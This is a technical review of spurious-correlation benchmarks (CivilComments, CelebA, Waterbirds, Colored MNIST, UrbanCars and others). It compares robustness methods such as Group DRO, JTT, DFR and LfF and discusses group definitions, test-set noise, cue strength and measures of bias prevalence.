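Many papers use a coarser version of CivilComments that records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, which, combined with the toxicity label, gives four groups. In the training set, 16.4% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those without. The correlation coefficient is 0.13, less than half of CelebA's. Predicting that a comment is toxic whenever it mentions an identity, and non-toxic otherwise, is correct 61.7% of the time, while predicting that every comment is non-toxic is correct 88.7% of the time.

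Merging the groups tends to raise the score because it averages good results with bad ones. The lowest of the sixteen accuracies in the table above is 69.2%. Averaging the accuracies on toxic comments, weighted by group size, gives about 75%, roughly what the same models would score on all toxic comments that mention an identity. (The figure is approximate because comments that mention any identity mention about 1.4 on average and are counted once for each.) Unlike the sixteen-group version, the four-group version also includes the 61% of test comments that mention no identity.

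Reported scores differ with the number of groups. Sun and colleagues trained and tested with four groups and got worst-group accuracies of 68.2% for ERM and 79.7% for Group DRO. *WILDS* reports 56.0% for ERM and 70.0% for Group DRO with sixteen groups. Differences in the models may explain part of the gap.

Sun and colleagues ran the code from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, but warn that their CivilComments results are not comparable with that paper's, because it used the coarse groups for training and the fine ones for testing. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes another variant, which trains on four groups based only on mentions of Black people and tests on all sixteen.

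Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) mix these versions in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, which lists 69.3% for JTT and 81.8% for DFR in the same column. The JTT score uses sixteen groups and the DFR score uses four, so the 12.5-point gap is little evidence of which method is better. LaBonte and colleagues, who produced the DFR score, left JTT's CivilComments result out of their own table because of this difference in groups.

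*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added finer groups for every pair of identities, such as non-toxic comments that mention both women and Black people, for a total of 72 groups. Every method's worst-group accuracy fell. Some drop was likely anyway, since the 72 groups include the original sixteen and adding groups can't raise the lowest accuracy. *WILDS* had avoided such combinations because many are too small for a reliable estimate.

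### Choosing one pair from forty attributes

CelebA has forty annotated attributes, so there are 1,560 ways to choose one as the label and another as the cue. Most later work uses the pair that Sagawa and colleagues chose.

The 2021 study of pseudo-attributes shows how typical the correlation between blond hair and gender is in CelebA. It fixed gender as the cue and considered the other 39 attributes as labels, dropping seven whose smallest test group had fewer than ten images. The study counted a correlation as harmful if an ERM network's overall accuracy exceeded its average over the four groups by more than about five points. Of the remaining 32 labels, 26 met this criterion. The other six included smiling, eyeglasses and black hair, so CelebA would have made a much less interesting benchmark with black hair as the label instead of blond.

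The table gives worst-group accuracies for some of these labels. The average covers the 26 labels with a harmful correlation.

| Label | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 41.0% | 87.9% |
| Grey hair | 42.5% | 88.6% |
| Wearing a hat | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Big nose | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Heavy makeup | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| Wearing a necklace | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| Smiling (no harmful correlation) | 88.5% | 88.5% |
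| Average of 26 labels | 36.8% | 68.0% |

Blond hair is typical in the gap between overall and group-averaged accuracy, ranking 14th of the 26 labels. But Group DRO works unusually well on it, with a worst-group accuracy that is the fourth highest of all the labels and 20 points above the method's average across them. Judging Group DRO only by the standard CelebA pair would therefore lead to overestimating how well it works on the other labels.

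The labels may explain some of this. Hair colour is fairly easy to see, and *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) lists blond hair as an attribute that does not depend on gender. It reports that annotators assigned some other attributes partly according to the gender they perceived. A classifier that ignored gender could not fully reproduce those labels.

Researchers who want a correlation that CelebA lacks have to create it. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses smiling as the label and gender and age as cues, so it rebuilds the dataset to make smiling people mostly young and female. The photographs are still natural, but the correlation comes from selective sampling, even though the dataset is still called CelebA.

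CivilComments was selected differently, as one of the WILDS datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. The WILDS team left out some distribution shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews that caused only modest losses. Neither CelebA nor CivilComments can therefore show how common harmful correlations are in ordinary data.

### Cues that overlap and carry meaning

A natural cue usually combines several properties. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes gender as probably the most complex cue among its datasets, because a network has to infer it from simpler features such as beards, makeup, hairstyle and chin shape. Some of these features are candidate cues themselves. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) analysed blond hair against seven candidate cues, including lipstick, age and big noses.

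The overlap can help a mitigation method. Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four distractors such as eyeglasses. Lipstick was evidently a good enough substitute for gender, since worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with the true gender labels but more than twice as high as ERM's.

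Defining groups by more attributes can also make Group DRO perform worse. In the pseudo-attribute study, Group DRO averaged 91.4% over the groups when gender was the only cue, but 81.1% when the groups also distinguished people with heavy makeup. The new groups were not harder in themselves, since ERM's average rose from 80.4% to 83.6% with the same change. A likely cause is that some of them, such as blond men with heavy makeup, have hardly any training images.

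Networks can also rely on a correlation in only one direction. The same study found that networks used makeup when predicting whether a person was "chubby", but did not use chubbiness when predicting makeup. The correlation coefficient is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. Constructed data can behave similarly too. On Colored MNIST, the study's ordinary network averaged 74.5% accuracy over the groups when recognising the digit and 99.95% when recognising the colour.

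A bigger difference from constructed data is that a natural cue can be part of what the label means. Changing the forest behind a gull doesn't change what bird it is, but some comments are toxic because of what they say about an identity. The original annotations include a separate category for identity attacks. A classifier that ignored every mention of an identity would miss some of these, so the aim has to be a classifier that doesn't treat a mention by itself as evidence of toxicity.

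All this makes it hard to say how strongly a network relies on a natural cue. CelebA has no useful counterpart to the colour-only and shape-only scores of Colored MNIST. The best gender-only classifier predicts "not blond" for everyone, so its score is the same as that of a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the more common label. The score of a perfect judge of hair colour is unknown because some of CelebA's labels are inconsistent or wrong.

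Worst-group accuracy can be low even when the supposed cue is implausible. In *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), networks learned to recognise blond hair from photographs of people not labelled "young". ERM's worst-group accuracy was 72.2% when the groups were based on smiling. It is hard to see why smiling would mislead a network about hair colour, so the rarity of blond hair is a more likely explanation.

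### What 180 photographs can measure

*ExMap* (2024) notes that CelebA's training, validation and test sets have nearly the same group proportions. Blond men are thus as rare in the test set as in training, with 180 of the 19,962 images. If a network classifies a share $p$ of such men correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{180}}$$

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points at an accuracy of 41% and 2.4 points at 88%. A measured accuracy of 88% is therefore compatible with a true value from about 83% to 93%. Reducing the standard error to one point at 88% accuracy would require about 1,060 blond men in the test set, or about 117,000 photographs in total at the current proportions.

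Differences between good methods are often smaller than this error. Sun and colleagues report worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 87.4% for Group DRO, 87.1% for training on equal-sized groups and 84.7% for a method that corrects the network's outputs for group size. Each of the 180 photographs of men in this group accounts for 0.56 points, so fewer than five photographs separate the highest of these accuracies from the lowest. Testing all methods on the same photographs removes some of the error, because the methods tend to fail on the same ones. But if two methods classified 18 of the 180 differently, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would still be about 2.4 points.

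Repeated training runs do not solve this, since every run uses the same test photographs. The pseudo-attribute study gives Group DRO's accuracy on blond men as 87.86%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over three runs. That standard deviation measures variation between training runs, and testing on a different sample of blond men could easily change the accuracy by 20 times as much.

Worst-group accuracy can be far less reliable for less commonly used pairs of label and attribute. For the label "no beard", most of the worst-group accuracies in the same study are multiples of 10% or averages of them, such as 20%, 33.3% and 40%. The group therefore apparently contains only ten photographs, presumably of women annotated as having a beard. With ten photographs, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

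CivilComments has larger groups. The smallest of its sixteen test groups, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points at ERM's accuracy of 57.4%. The WILDS team tripled the original test set and merged several identities to reach that size. Taking the lowest of sixteen noisy scores also makes a model look slightly worse than it is, because the lowest score tends to be low partly by chance. In the four-group version, the smallest group has 6,455 comments and the standard error is at most 0.6 points, but the score no longer shows which identity a model handles badly.

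## Experiments that vary the strength and ease of the spurious cue

The main advantage of constructed data is that researchers can make two versions of a benchmark that differ in one property of the cue, train the same network on both, and attribute the difference in worst-group accuracy to that property. They have varied how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how early in training a network learns the cue, and how many cues each picture contains.

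### From 95% to 100% on Waterbirds

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed JTT, tested eleven methods on the usual Waterbirds data, in which 95% of birds have the matching background, and on a version in which all of them do. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | 95% | 100% |
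|---|---|---|
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Reweighting by group | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| CnC | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| IRM | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| GALS | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |

CnC infers the groups from a first network, as JTT does. CVaR DRO focuses on the examples with the highest loss, regardless of group. GALS and SupER, the paper's own method, use a model trained on images and text to direct the network's attention.

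The ranking of methods at 95% barely predicts the ranking at 100%. The rank correlation between the two is 0.05, and DFR drops from first place to tenth.

As a control, Liu and colleagues trained and tested ERM on the birds with the backgrounds removed. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% for the 95% version and 83.0% for the 100% version. The birds are therefore about equally hard to recognise in both versions, and most of ERM's 18.5-point loss must come from the backgrounds.

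Five methods did better than 85.6% on the 95% version, even though their images still had the backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that these methods are overfitted to the benchmark. Class imbalance could also explain the result, because removing the backgrounds leaves waterbirds as rare as before, while most of the five methods also give waterbirds more weight.

Scores collapse at 100% because the training set has no minority images left to weight more heavily. DFR's score is within two points of ERM's, which suggests that its last layer was also fitted on data without those groups. On the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, whose training sets also lack the minority groups, Liu and colleagues list identical scores for reweighting and ERM of 72.9%, 52.7% and 50.7%.

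If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, the same images and labels also fit the task of telling water from land, and no method can work out from the data alone which task is intended. SupER gets this information by giving the word "bird" to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and using the regions that CLIP responds to as a guide. Outside information is not enough by itself, since GALS also uses a vision-language model and scored only 55.0%.

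### From 80% to 99% on Colored MNIST

Park and colleagues raised the correlation in smaller steps. The table gives worst-group accuracies on their version of Colored MNIST, where label noise limits any method to about 75%. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. SCER is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
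| ERM | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 71.4% | 10.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| Resampling | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% |
| PDE | 72.9% | 70.2% | 70.0% | 47.5% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% |

At cue strengths up to 95%, the five mitigation methods stay within about three points of each other. At 99%, they differ by up to 46 points, and LISA falls from second place to last. PDE rises from last at 95% to second, but the order of PDE and resampling is uncertain because their standard deviations at 99% are 8.9 and 10.0 points.

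Raising the correlation from 95% to 99% also shrinks the smallest group from 731 images to 138. Because of label noise, about 35 of those 138 images probably show a digit that contradicts their label, which leaves roughly 100 from which a network can learn the right rule.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that how the exceptions are divided among the classes matters as much as how many there are. They removed one minority group and kept 3,000 images in the other, so colour still matched the label in 27,000 of the 30,000 training images, as in the 90% setting. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.7% to 44.1%, and resampling's fell from 70.8% to 16.3%.

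The comparison leaves out most group-inference methods. Apart from ERM, Park and colleagues kept only methods with a worst-group accuracy above 70%, which excluded JTT at 65.2%, DFR at 67.3% and LfF at 4.1%. Their results therefore don't show how these methods respond to a stronger correlation.

### When a spurious cue can be removed at all

For methods such as IRM, the average strength of the correlation is less important than how much it varies between training environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this variation with a separation parameter $\gamma$. It is based on the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the reliable features. For a linear model with Gaussian data, they show that the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

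$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number that carry reliable information and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Doubling the separation therefore saves as many examples as quadrupling the number of environments. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, no amount of data is enough.

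Even with enough data, finding the reliable feature may be computationally infeasible. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets that hide this feature in a combination of a few variables among many, and add another variable whose correlation with the label varies across environments. An exhaustive search finds the reliable feature from a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is hard. Under that assumption, fast methods can fail on some data. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that they usually fail on photographs.

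The experiments on Colored MNIST are closer to ordinary practice. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% on the shifted test data, ten points below a network given only greyscale images. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91.0%, two points below the greyscale network and only one point above ERM. The greyscale network's 93.0% is far above the 75% that the benchmark's usual label noise would allow, so this version evidently has little or no noise, and ERM is much less likely to favour colour.

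Zhou and colleagues also compared a bias of 0.9 with no bias on Waterbirds and CelebA. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, 0.9 | Waterbirds, 0.0 | CelebA, 0.9 | CelebA, 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| IRM | 74% | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Group DRO | 79% | 87% | 85% | 91% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but without bias they are only two or three points apart. ERM's 84% on unbiased Waterbirds is close to the 85.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with the backgrounds removed, so about 15% of the images in the worst group seem to be hard for reasons unrelated to the background. Removing a bias is different from making it vary between environments, so these figures do not test Zhou and colleagues' formula, even though the paper calls the unbiased setting more "diverse".

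In all these experiments, methods keep their ranking or stay nearly tied as long as every group has a fair number of training images. The large changes in ranking occur at 99% and 100% correlation, where few or no minority images remain.

### Cues that networks learn early or late

Group-inference methods assume that a network learns the spurious cue first, so that its early behaviour shows which examples contradict the cue. Joshi and colleagues built the two versions of SpuCoSun to test what happens when this assumption holds less well.

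The task is to classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. Each image also contains a generated object, and in 98.5% of the training images for each class, the object is of the type paired with that class. Recreational scenes, for example, usually come with a golf ball in the fast version, and with a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball in the slow version. The greater variety makes the cue harder to learn, though networks still learn it before they learn to recognise the scene.

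The table gives worst-group accuracies. SPARE and EIIL are group-inference methods like JTT. SSA uses a validation set with group labels to infer the groups in the training data.

| Method | Slow cue | Fast cue | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 21.9% | +7.4 |
| JTT | 55.8% | 63.5% | −7.7 |
| SPARE | 62.2% | 66.3% | −4.1 |
| EIIL | 65.9% | 64.4% | +1.5 |
| SSA | 68.7% | 66.0% | +2.7 |
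| DFR | 67.3% | 68.2% | −0.9 |
| Group balancing | 69.9% | 64.4% | +5.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 64.7% | +0.8 |
| PDE | 67.6% | 66.0% | +1.6 |

The slow cue harms ERM less but makes JTT and SPARE less effective. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that learns the cue slowly already relies partly on the scene early in training, so it classifies some minority images correctly. A method that looks for early mistakes then groups these images with the majority. To check this, they counted the minority images that the methods had placed in majority groups and found more of them with the slow cue.

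EIIL does not fit this account well. It scored 1.5 points higher with the slow cue, but the difference could be chance, since the standard deviation on the fast version was 3.2 points. On the slow version, EIIL trails PDE by only 1.7 points and is slightly ahead of Group DRO, although Joshi and colleagues write that it falls far behind methods with full group labels.

Group balancing, which uses the true group labels, scored 5.5 points higher with the slow cue than with the fast one. This suggests that a slow cue is easier to resist when the groups are known. It may therefore be fairer to compare each inference method with group balancing on the same version. With the fast cue, JTT is 0.9 points behind group balancing, EIIL matches it and SPARE is 1.9 points ahead. With the slow cue, they are 14.1, 4.0 and 7.7 points behind. By this measure, all three do worse with the slow cue, but EIIL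 declines the least.

The ranking also changes: SPARE ranks second of the nine methods with the fast cue and seventh with the slow one, while group balancing rises from a tie for sixth to first. Both versions have the same correlation strength and group sizes, so a benchmark with only one kind of cue could give a misleading ranking even if its correlation were realistic.

### Two cues in one picture

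UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, adds a second cue. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed another object next to it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Every class therefore has four groups:

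| Background | Object | Share of class |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% |

The training set has about 8,000 images, but the smallest group has only about ten per class. Its accuracy usually determines the worst-group accuracy, which does not show which cue caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore average the group accuracies, weighted by the training proportions, and report how far accuracy falls below that average when only the background conflicts, when only the object conflicts, and when both do.

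In these experiments, methods that reduced a network's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on the other. This is probably because the object still matches the car 95% of the time after a method balances the backgrounds within each class. The background no longer helps, so the object becomes the most useful shortcut left. A benchmark that measures only reliance on the background would count that method as a success.

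Methods do better when they have labels for both cues. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments on UrbanCars with all eight groups, worst-group accuracy was 56.8% for ERM, 82.7% for group balancing and 84.3% for PDE. These results cover only known cues, and real photographs may contain others that nobody has labelled.

Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They controlled only whether the cue appeared in the test images.

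They compared this standard network with one trained on restyled images, which are meant to reduce reliance on texture. The watermark raised the second network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, 12 more than for the standard network, which could mean that the second network relied on the watermark more. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so 12 points is six images. The watermark also lowered the second network's overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7. UrbanCars gives clearer evidence of the trade-off, because its makers controlled both cues and balanced the test groups.

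Like UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals has eight groups, but it has four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds correlate with land or water backgrounds, and the dogs with indoor or outdoor ones. ERM's worst-group accuracy on it was 39.0%, and the best method, PDE, reached 70.1%. Across their datasets, Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. The number of groups may not be the cause of the wider gap, because SpuCoSun, the dataset with sixteen groups, also has the strongest correlation.

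### Why strength alone does not settle reliance

Label noise explains why networks use colour on Colored MNIST, but not why ERM uses the background on Waterbirds. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for an explanation in the simplest cases they could define. In these cases, the reliable features predict the label perfectly, a linear classifier can use them, and the cue has only two values and is related to the reliable features only through the label.

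The first example has one reliable feature, equal to the label, and one cue, which matches the label with probability $p$. All the data lie on four points. The max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, ignores the cue completely for any $p$ below 1, even $p = 0.99$.

Real images differ because they are harder to separate. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more training examples. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the smallest weights that separate all the examples by the reliable features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the size needed for just the minority examples. Since there are few minority examples, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is smaller. A classifier can then save on weights by using the cue for the majority and the reliable features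 for the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in size geometric skew, and show that the weight on the cue, $w_{\text{sp}}$, obeys

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

when the cue takes the values 1 and −1 and the classifier must separate every training example by a margin of at least 1. If $r$ is 0.01, the weight on the cue is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then shifts the classifier's output by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11 and a reversal does little damage. A stronger correlation lowers $r$ by shrinking the minority, but $r$ also depends on how hard the particular images are to separate. Two datasets with the same correlation strength can therefore produce very different reliance on the cue.

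A second effect, statistical skew, comes from the training process and can occur even on the four points. The first steps of gradient descent increase the weight on the cue in proportion to $2p - 1$. Later steps reduce its relative influence, but very slowly. In data without geometric skew, after training for time $t$, the cue's contribution relative to that of the reliable features is at most of the order of

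$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

The bound's numerator is 1.4 at a correlation of 80%, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. Its denominator is the logarithm of the training time, so halving the bound requires squaring the training time. A network trained for an ordinary number of steps may therefore still rely on a cue that it would eventually ignore with more training.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew with an experiment that avoids the usual confounding of correlation strength with group size. They made two copies of each image, one with the cue matching the label and one with it conflicting, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. This strengthened the correlation but left the set of distinct images unchanged, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the skewed data relied more on the cue, both on MNIST, where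 the cue was an extra image channel, and on CIFAR-10, where it was a coloured line.

The distinction between statistical and geometric skew helps explain when reweighting works. Giving a minority image ten times the weight changes the loss as much as adding nine copies of it, so reweighting can cancel statistical skew. But it adds no new images, so the geometric skew remains. This fits the results on Colored MNIST at 99%, where resampling and Group DRO had the true group labels but few distinct examples from the smallest group. The fit is only suggestive, because the theorems cover linear classifiers and exclude label noise, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in other ways too.

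### Setting the strength in natural photographs

Experimenters can also vary natural data by selecting which examples to include. MetaShift, a collection of natural photographs sorted by context, provides training sets at different distances from the test set. Liu and colleagues used four of these training sets, with distances from 0.44 to 1.43, and tested on groups that were absent from training. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% at the smallest distance to 52.6% at the largest. CnC ranked first of seven methods at the smallest distance, with 81.1%, and last at the largest, with 49.6%. Rankings can therefore change with natural photographs as well as composite images, although photographs from different contexts also differ in more than the cue.

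Experiments that construct or select images do not show which settings occur in practice, and most of these experiments used very strong correlations. The weakest setting in Park and colleagues' experiments, 80%, still gives Colored MNIST a correlation coefficient of about 0.6, compared with 0.31 for CelebA's hair-colour task and 0.13 for the four-group version of CivilComments.

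## How biased real data is, and what happens when a benchmark imitates it

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured how biased some collected datasets are and then weakened the bias in Colored MNIST to resemble them. LfF, which beat ERM under the usual severe bias, lost to it by more than 20 points. (A revision of 2025 has the title *Towards Real-world Debiasing*.)

### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

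A correlation coefficient gives one number for a whole dataset. Kuang and colleagues instead score each value of the cue separately, since one background may reveal a lot about the label and another almost nothing. The bias magnitude of a cue value $a$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distribution in the whole dataset and the distribution among examples with that value:

$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

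It is zero if the cue value carries no information about the label. Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Prv}(\theta) = \sum_{a\,:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

The comparison with the whole dataset matters because many papers report only how often a cue value occurs with a label. If 95% of all comments are harmless, about 95% of the comments that contain the word "Tuesday" will be harmless too, even though the word and the label are uncorrelated.

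Take an invented set of 1,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, with the location as the cue:

| Location | Dogs | Cats | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 95 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Garden | 155 | 145 | 0.001 |
| Indoors | 250 | 350 | 0.014 |

At a threshold of 0.1, only the beach counts as biased, so the prevalence is 0.10. Kuang and colleagues call the 900 photographs without a beach bias-neutral. Waterbirds-style benchmarks have no such examples, because every background is correlated with one of the classes.

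The prevalence depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would add the indoor photographs and raise the prevalence to 0.70. The magnitude is infinite whenever a class never appears with some cue value, which can easily happen by chance if that value is rare.

### Where collected datasets fall

Kuang and colleagues applied these measures to COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and COMPAS, the output of a commercial tool that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. They looked at gender and skateboards in COCO, and at race and risk level in COMPAS. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the existing benchmarks.

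CelebA is harder to place. The appendix plots it with heavy makeup as the label and gender as the cue, and describes the result as the same "diagonal distribution" that the constructed benchmarks have. The usual hair-colour task is different. The group counts given earlier are enough to calculate its magnitudes, along with those of Waterbirds and the four-group version of CivilComments:

| Dataset | Cue value | Share of examples | Magnitude | Prevalence at 0.1 |
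|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water | 26% | 0.96 | 1 |
| | Land | 74% | 0.43 | |
| CelebA, blond hair | Men | 42% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Women | 58% | 0.03 | |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| | No identity mentioned | 60% | 0.01 | |

The hair-colour task thus falls between COMPAS and the constructed benchmarks, though its prevalence would be 1 at a threshold of 0.02 and 0 at 0.2. CivilComments is less biased than COCO or COMPAS. If each identity is treated as a separate yes-or-no cue, only mentions of Black people pass the threshold. Their magnitude is 0.11, and they occur in 3.6% of test comments.

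The claim that real bias has low prevalence therefore rests on measurements of two datasets, with some support from plots of census and credit data that also lack the diagonal pattern. COMPAS is an odd choice here because its risk levels come from an algorithm. The 0.15 describes how that algorithm's scores vary with race, and records of actual reoffending might give a different figure.

The COCO figure covers one pair of attributes out of the many in the dataset. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues point out in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* that real datasets often contain a large number of correlated features, while mitigation work targets the most prominent one. *Men Also Do Laundry*, which analyses COCO and CelebA among other datasets, shows that models can also exploit combinations of attributes that the usual metrics miss. Most of the data can be biased even when each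 cue has a low prevalence. If a dataset had ten independent cues, each with a prevalence of 0.08, 57% of the examples would carry at least one biased value.

### Why rare labels and cues lower prevalence

Kuang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that high prevalence should be unusual. Their argument is that when a label and a cue have two values each, both cue values can be strongly biased only if the cue is about as common as the label it goes with. Suppose 10% of a set of photographs show waterbirds but half show water. Most of the photographs with water must then show landbirds, so water cannot be strong evidence of a waterbird.

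To make this exact, let $p$ be the share of examples with the label and $s$ the share with the cue. A cue value shifts the probability of its label, and that shift has a maximum, reached when the value makes the label certain. If both cue values must achieve at least a fraction $\theta$ of their maximum, the proof implies

$$\frac{\theta p}{1 - p + \theta p} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{p}{p + \theta(1-p)}$$

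The requirement is strict only when the bias is severe. If a label applies to 10% of the examples, the cue must appear in 8% to 12% of them when $\theta = 0.8$, but it can appear in anywhere from 1% to 53% when $\theta = 0.1$. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the cue's share must approach the label's share.

Even when the label and the cue have equal shares, prevalence can still be low if both shares are small. Suppose each appears in 5% of the examples, and the cue achieves 90% of its maximum shift. The cue's presence raises the probability of the label from 5% to 90.5%, a magnitude of 2.04. Its absence raises the probability of the other label only from 95% to 99.5%, a magnitude of 0.07, so at a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 0.05. If the label and cue each had a share of 50%, both magnitudes would be 0.83 and the prevalence would be 1.

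This is a good reason to expect low prevalence wherever the cue or the label is rare, as skateboards are, but it doesn't establish how often that happens in practice. High prevalence also doesn't require perfectly even shares. Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1 with 23% waterbirds and 26% water backgrounds. CelebA's hair-colour task fails the matching condition more clearly, with 15% blond people and 58% women.

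### The same digits with less bias

To find out what milder bias does to mitigation methods, Kuang and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten background colours. They kept the images and changed only how the colours go with the digits:

- Severe bias, the usual setting, pairs each colour with one digit in 98% of the images that have that colour.
- Mild bias pairs them in 50% of the images.
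- Sparse bias pairs one colour with one digit at 98% and spreads the other nine colours with no pairing of their own.

They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR10, where the cue is a type of image corruption, such as noise or blur. The table gives accuracy on test images whose cue is associated with the wrong class. DisEnt is related to LfF but also swaps cue features between training images.

| Data | Bias | ERM | LfF | DisEnt |
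|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Severe | 48.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| | Mild | 91.1% | 68.4% | 73.9% |
| | Sparse | 85.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | Severe | 29.4% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| | Mild | 62.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| | Sparse | 55.9% | 47.7% | 52.5% |

Both methods beat ERM under severe bias and lose to it in every other row. On Colored MNIST, LfF's accuracy hardly changes between severe and mild bias, while ERM's nearly doubles. Under mild bias, LfF's accuracy on the easy images, where the colour matches the digit, was 80.3%, compared with 97.7% for ERM, and this loss did not come with a gain on the hard images. With no bias, LfF averaged 70.2% and ERM 94.1%, a large loss in accuracy for anyone who applies LfF as a precaution.

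The cause is LfF's biased network, which is meant to do badly only on images that contradict the cue. This works under severe bias, since the network can classify nearly all the images by colour. Under sparse bias, about 90% of the images have a colour that isn't tied to any digit, so the network has to learn the shapes of digits as well. It then does well on those neutral images, so LfF gives them low weight, although they are the best images for learning the digits without interference from the cue.

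Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training on the sparse version and found this pattern. LfF also generally improved as they increased the number of paired colours from one to ten. Mild bias probably causes trouble in much the same way, because a network that relied on colour alone would be wrong half the time.

The proposed remedy, Debias in Destruction (DiD), trains the biased network on data in which the features that define the class have been damaged. For digits and objects, it cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys shapes but preserves colours. For text, it shuffles the words, and for hair colour in CelebA, it converts the photographs to greyscale. The final network still trains on intact data.

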